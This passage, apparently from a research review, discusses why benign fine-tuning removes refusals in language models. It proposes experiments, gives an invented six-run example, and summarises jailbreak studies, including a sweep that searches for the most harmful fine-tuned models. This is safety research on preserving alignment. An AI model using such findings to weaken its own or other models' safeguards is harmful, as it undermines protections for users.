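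A nine-point spread between seeds is about as large as the smallest benefit Guo and colleagues found from avoiding examples that resemble harmful data, but it could hardly explain the 65-point gap between plain fine-tuning and A-GEM in the maths runs of Alssum and colleagues.

The starting model is itself the product of one random run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small pretrained models the same safety training, running it twice on each model with the examples in a different order. They then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse disguised harmful requests. The choice of pretraining data explained about 49% of the variation between models, the particular pretraining run 32%, and the order of the safety training examples 19%.

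The pretraining run mostly determined which prompts succeeded. Failure rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.98 between two models from the same run and at 0.81 between models from different runs on the same data. These models had only a billion weights, and Chang and colleagues did not fine-tune them further on benign data. But if larger models behave similarly, repeating an experiment on Llama-2-7b-Chat with new fine-tuning seeds would miss the variation from pretraining.

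## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

To separate the possible causes of safety loss, researchers need experiments for which the four explanations predict different results. Most experiments so far have changed several of these causes at once, so better measurements alone would not settle the dispute.

| Experiment | Unstable optimisation | Path geometry | Data conflict | Inherent trade-off | Has anyone run it? |
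|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare safety at equal task performance across many settings | Steady runs keep nearly all refusals | Even steady runs lose refusals, unless the method changes the path | Better examples make the best models safer | Past some point, nothing makes the best models safer | In part: Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues |
| Lower the learning rate, with rate × steps fixed | Refusals recover | Loss stays about the same | Loss stays about the same | Loss stays about the same | In part: Kim and colleagues |
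| Change the batch noise, with total movement fixed | Noisier runs lose more refusals | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference | Not by Kim, Qi or Joshi and their colleagues |
| Change the examples, with the skill and settings fixed | Little difference, unless the gradients differ in size | Some difference, if the curvature changes | Large difference | No set of examples avoids the loss | In part: He and colleagues |
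| Search for a model that is both good at the task and safe | Search can succeed | Search can succeed | Search can succeed | Search always fails | Yes: Alssum and colleagues |

Since the causes can act together, many real results will fall between these predictions.

### Comparing models that are equally good at the task

A fair comparison starts with a task the original model does badly. Researchers would train the model with many combinations of learning rate, batch size and training length, and save the weights often during each run. They would test every saved model and find the safest one at each level of task accuracy. Comparing models at the same accuracy prevents a run from looking safer merely because it learned less.

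The next step is to change one thing, such as the training examples, and repeat the whole sweep. Suppose the safest model with 70% accuracy had an ASR of 12% in the first sweep and 4% in the second. The frontier has moved, so at least 8 of the original 12 points were avoidable at 70% accuracy.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues came close to this design with their 400 models, but they used only one learning rate. Joshi and colleagues varied the learning rate but gave safety little weight when choosing settings.

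*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) limits how often safety gets worse during fine-tuning, instead of adding an average safety loss to the task loss, as is usual. It reports better task performance and fewer safety regressions than the usual approach, which suggests that the trade-off between safety and task performance depends partly on the training method. If so, a trade-off curve drawn through models trained the usual way would overstate how much safety has to be given up for a given level of task performance.

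In the widest sweep of settings, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026, *TamperBench*) looked for the most harmful models rather than the safest. They tested 21 open-weight models under several kinds of fine-tuning. For the benign runs, they trained on 1,350 passages from a collection of books. They tried 40 combinations for each model and training method, with learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and between 16 and 1,024 steps. From each set of 40, they picked the most harmful model whose score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had fallen by no more than 10% of its original value.

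Benign fine-tuning still made models more harmful under this rule. The result shows how much safety a developer could lose without a large drop in general ability. How much a careful developer would have to lose depends on the safest of the 40 models. Even that model might not be close to the frontier, because the search software steered later trials towards harmful settings. The book passages also taught no skill that the team could score.

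Picking the safest model from a large sweep favours lucky results. Suppose 40 models all have a true ASR of 10%, and each gets its own random set of 200 harmful prompts. The lowest measured ASR would typically be less than 6%. Researchers should therefore test the selected models again on new prompts.

### Smaller steps over the same training time

A team could fine-tune the model with smaller steps and proportionally more of them. The model should then keep refusing harmful requests if large steps caused the safety loss, but not if the cause was the path the weights follow during training.

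The batch size has to stay the same, and any warm-up or decay of the learning rate has to stretch over the longer run. That run also passes through the data more often, so the dataset should be large enough that the model doesn't memorise it.

Testing three learning rates is much more informative than testing two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss on refusals rises by 0.30 at the highest rate, 0.21 at half that rate and 0.165 at a quarter. Each halving of the rate halves the part of the rise caused by step size, so the rise would approach 0.12 as the steps shrink toward zero.

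Kim and colleagues appear to have run one suitable pair in their epoch experiment, with ten epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and four at 5 × 10⁻⁵. At about 900 steps per epoch, the learning rate times the number of steps is about 0.18 in both runs. The attack success rate was much lower at the lower learning rate, which favours the instability explanation. But it was still 8.56%, and we can't tell from two learning rates whether smaller steps would have removed the rest.

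More pairs may already exist in the *TamperBench* sweep. For example, multiplying learning rate by number of steps gives almost the same value for a run of 1,024 steps at 10⁻⁵ as for one of 64 steps at 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Hossain and colleagues kept the batch size at 16, so comparing such runs would need little or no new training.

Ordinary learning-rate sweeps are harder to interpret. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety after benign fine-tuning, varied the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. Robustness declined smoothly as the rate rose, and the ranking of the safety methods did not change. But the rest of the training procedure stayed the same, so the higher rates probably moved the weights further overall, not just in larger steps.

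### Changing the noise and nothing else

Changing the batch size is a poor way to vary gradient noise, because it usually changes the number of steps too. One solution is to compare two runs that each draw 256 examples at every step. The first run uses the average gradient of all 256, and the second uses the average of 16 picked from them at random. Both take the same number of steps at the same learning rate, and their gradients point the same way on average, but the second run has about four times as much noise.

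Noise also moves the weights, so the total distance needs checking. Suppose each step moves the weights by 1 unit in a consistent direction, plus a random 10 units in the noisy run or 2.5 in the quiet one. After 900 steps, both runs have moved 900 units in the consistent direction. The noise partly cancels out and adds up to 10 × √900 = 300 units in one run and 75 in the other. In a space with billions of dimensions, the two parts are almost at right angles, so the total distances are

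√(900² + 300²) ≈ 949 and √(900² + 75²) ≈ 903.

Stopping the noisy run after about 855 steps would make the distances equal. If that run still lost many more refusals than the other, noise would be the likely cause. If both lost the same number, the instability explanation would have to depend on step size alone.

With AdamW, noise also shrinks the steps, as the four-gradient example showed. Researchers would therefore have to measure how far the weights moved and adjust the learning rate or stopping point. Kim, Qi and Joshi all varied the batch size, but none of their comparisons kept the total movement equal.

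### Searching for a model that has both

Researchers can also look for a model that does the task well and still refuses harmful requests. Replay, or joint training on the full task and safety datasets, can show that such a model exists, even if ordinary fine-tuning never reaches it.

One success on a task is enough to refute the claim that safety and capability must conflict there. Chen and colleagues start from the view that gaining capability through fine-tuning "inevitably compromises safety". Alssum and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Plain fine-tuning gave 95.4% accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.2%. A-GEM, which uses stored safety examples to correct the gradients, gave the same accuracy with an ASR of 1.6%. The extra 4.6 points of ASR under plain fine-tuning therefore brought no gain in accuracy.

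The same experiment shows why failing to find a method that preserves both safety and accuracy is weak evidence of an inherent trade-off. Refresh learning, which combines replay with a step that deliberately forgets some information, lowered the ASR to 0.2% but cut accuracy to 87.3%. A team that had tried only this method might have concluded that safety requires giving up eight points of accuracy.

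Replay also worked in Gemma-2B. On maths problems, dark experience replay lowered the model's ASR from 78.8% with plain fine-tuning to 4.0%, and raised its accuracy from 30.4% to 32.6%. These runs may have included some harmful examples, which would inflate the first ASR, but the replay model was still both safer and more accurate.

Whether training finds a good model can depend on the learning rate. Yang and colleagues compared their method with two defences that add safety data to training. Both defences worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and harmfulness rose quickly outside it. A replay experiment at a single learning rate could therefore fail to find a good model even if one exists.

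Even if replay works, that doesn't show what caused the original loss, because replay may teach refusals again instead of preserving them. *ASCENT* (2026) includes a control for this. Its method alternates safety training with task training that suppresses the parts of an update that damage safety. In the control, the model gets the same safety training on the same schedule, but the task training is ordinary LoRA. The control was much safer than plain fine-tuning, and the full method was safer still without losing task performance. Repeated safety training therefore explains only part of the benefit.

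Once researchers have found a model that is both safe and skilled at the task, they could continue training it on the task alone. If the model already fits the task data almost perfectly, the average gradient is close to zero. Very small steps should then barely change the model, while large, noisy ones might still push it out of the safety basin. If the model stopped refusing harmful requests only in the run with large steps, that would be strong evidence for instability, because it would already have learned the skill.

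### A worked example

In this invented example, a model starts with 40% accuracy on a maths test and an attack success rate of 2%. A team fine-tunes it six times with the same batch size.

| Run | Training data | Learning rate | Steps | Maths accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard maths examples | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 400 | 70% | 30% |
| B | Standard maths examples | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,000 | 71% | 14% |
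| C | Standard maths examples | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 | 71% | 11% |
| D | Standard maths examples | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 400 | 44% | 2% |
| E | Other examples of the same maths | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 | 71% | 6% |
| F | Standard examples plus replay | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 | 72% | 3% |

Run F is more accurate and safer than A, B, C and E, so it dominates all four. No run dominates D or F. D is the safest, but it is much less accurate than F.

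Runs A, B and C all have the same product of learning rate and number of steps, 0.02. The attack success rate (ASR) falls by 16 points from A to B but by only 3 from B to C, and extending the trend to infinitely small steps gives an ASR of about 10%. Large steps therefore explain roughly 20 of the 28 points by which run A raised the original ASR.

Something else must explain the other 8 points. Run E used different examples and was as accurate as run C, but its ASR was 5 points lower, so a model can learn the skill without those 5 points. Run F reached 72% accuracy with an ASR only 1 point above the original model's. At most 1 of run A's 28 points was therefore unavoidable, and even that could be due to chance.

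These results don't separate data conflict from path geometry. Changing the examples changes both the gradients and the curvature, and replay changes the path as well as the goal. Measuring how quickly damage grows early in training could separate them, because under the quartic law it grows much faster with training time for a curved path than for direct conflict.

If the ASR had also been about 11% for E and F, an inherent trade-off would look more plausible. But the team would have tried only one other dataset and one kind of replay, so a seventh run might still have found a safer model.

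A sweep that included only runs A and D could mislead. Both took 400 steps, but D's learning rate × steps was a twenty-fifth of A's and it gained only 4 points in maths, so the comparison doesn't show that lowering the learning rate solves the problem. It also doesn't show that each gain in accuracy requires a loss of safety, because run F is a counterexample.

*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) found the same kinds of run in a real learning-rate sweep, though it measured general abilities and not refusals. At some learning rates the model learned almost nothing, at some it improved on the new task, and at others it got worse at both the new task and earlier ones. A small loss of earlier abilities therefore meant little unless the model had also learned something.

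### Controls

Even a well-matched experiment needs a check on whether distance alone could explain the damage. After fine-tuning, researchers could take the original model and move its weights by the same distance in a random direction. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* includes a theorem about this case. For a small random change of length η in a model with *n* weights, the theorem gives an expected damage of about

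η² Tr(*F*) / (2*n*),

where Tr(*F*) is the total Fisher information for refusals. In the two-weight model, the total is 100 + 1 = 101. A random change of length 0.02 does about 0.01 of damage on average, half as much as a change of the same length along the sensitive weight *a*. If the model had a billion weights and the same total, the expected damage would be about 0.00000000002.

A random change should therefore do far less damage than fine-tuning over the same distance. If it did as much, distance alone could explain the lost refusals. If it did much less, direction must matter, but this wouldn't identify the cause because it is consistent with all four explanations.

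Earlier noise tests didn't match the size of the random change to the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. If fine-tuning moved a model with 7 billion weights by a total distance of 40, the matching random noise would have a standard deviation of 40/√7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0005 per weight, about an eighth of the level at which Kim and colleagues found that refusals had disappeared. A careful control would also match the distance in each layer, since fine-tuning may change some layers more than others.

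Random changes can also appear to make a model safer. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) added noise to models that had been fine-tuned on partly harmful data. More noise lowered the harmfulness score but also reduced accuracy on the task. Unlike Kim's models, which started out safe, these were already harmful before the noise was added. The scoring may matter as well, because Kim's search for refusal phrases counts nonsense as unsafe, while the moderation model used in *Panacea* probably doesn't. Researchers therefore need to check that the altered models still write sensible answers.

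Each setting must also be run with several seeds. The nine-point spread between seeds in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* suggests a standard deviation of about four points, so a team would need about ten runs of each setting for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

Training on several datasets that teach the same skill would show whether a result depends on one collection of examples. Ideally, researchers would train on every dataset at every learning rate. Wang and colleagues did this with their groups of Dolly examples in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, and at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ even the riskiest group led to an attack success rate of only 13.9%. But the groups came from a general dataset, so they couldn't be compared at equal skill.

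Larger models need separate tests with benign data. Hossain and colleagues ran their benign sweeps on models with up to 8 billion weights, and their few runs on larger models used harmful data. A larger model might have more room for both a new skill and its old refusals, so a trade-off found in a small model might disappear in a larger one.

Finally, short runs can miss damage that builds up slowly, as it did with LoRA on 5,000 examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang et al.) extended some runs from 300 to 1,000 steps to check whether the safety loss persisted. Saving models throughout such runs is important because harmfulness can rise and then fall.

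The attack success rate (ASR) may stop being informative early in a fine-tuning run. Guo and colleagues aligned a Llama model with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Its ASR rose from 0% to 66.96% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, but only to 67.88% after 5,000. The model had already stopped refusing most harmful requests after 100 examples, so the ASR could barely measure any further damage. Tracking the probability of a refusal from the first few steps would show how the loss of safety began.
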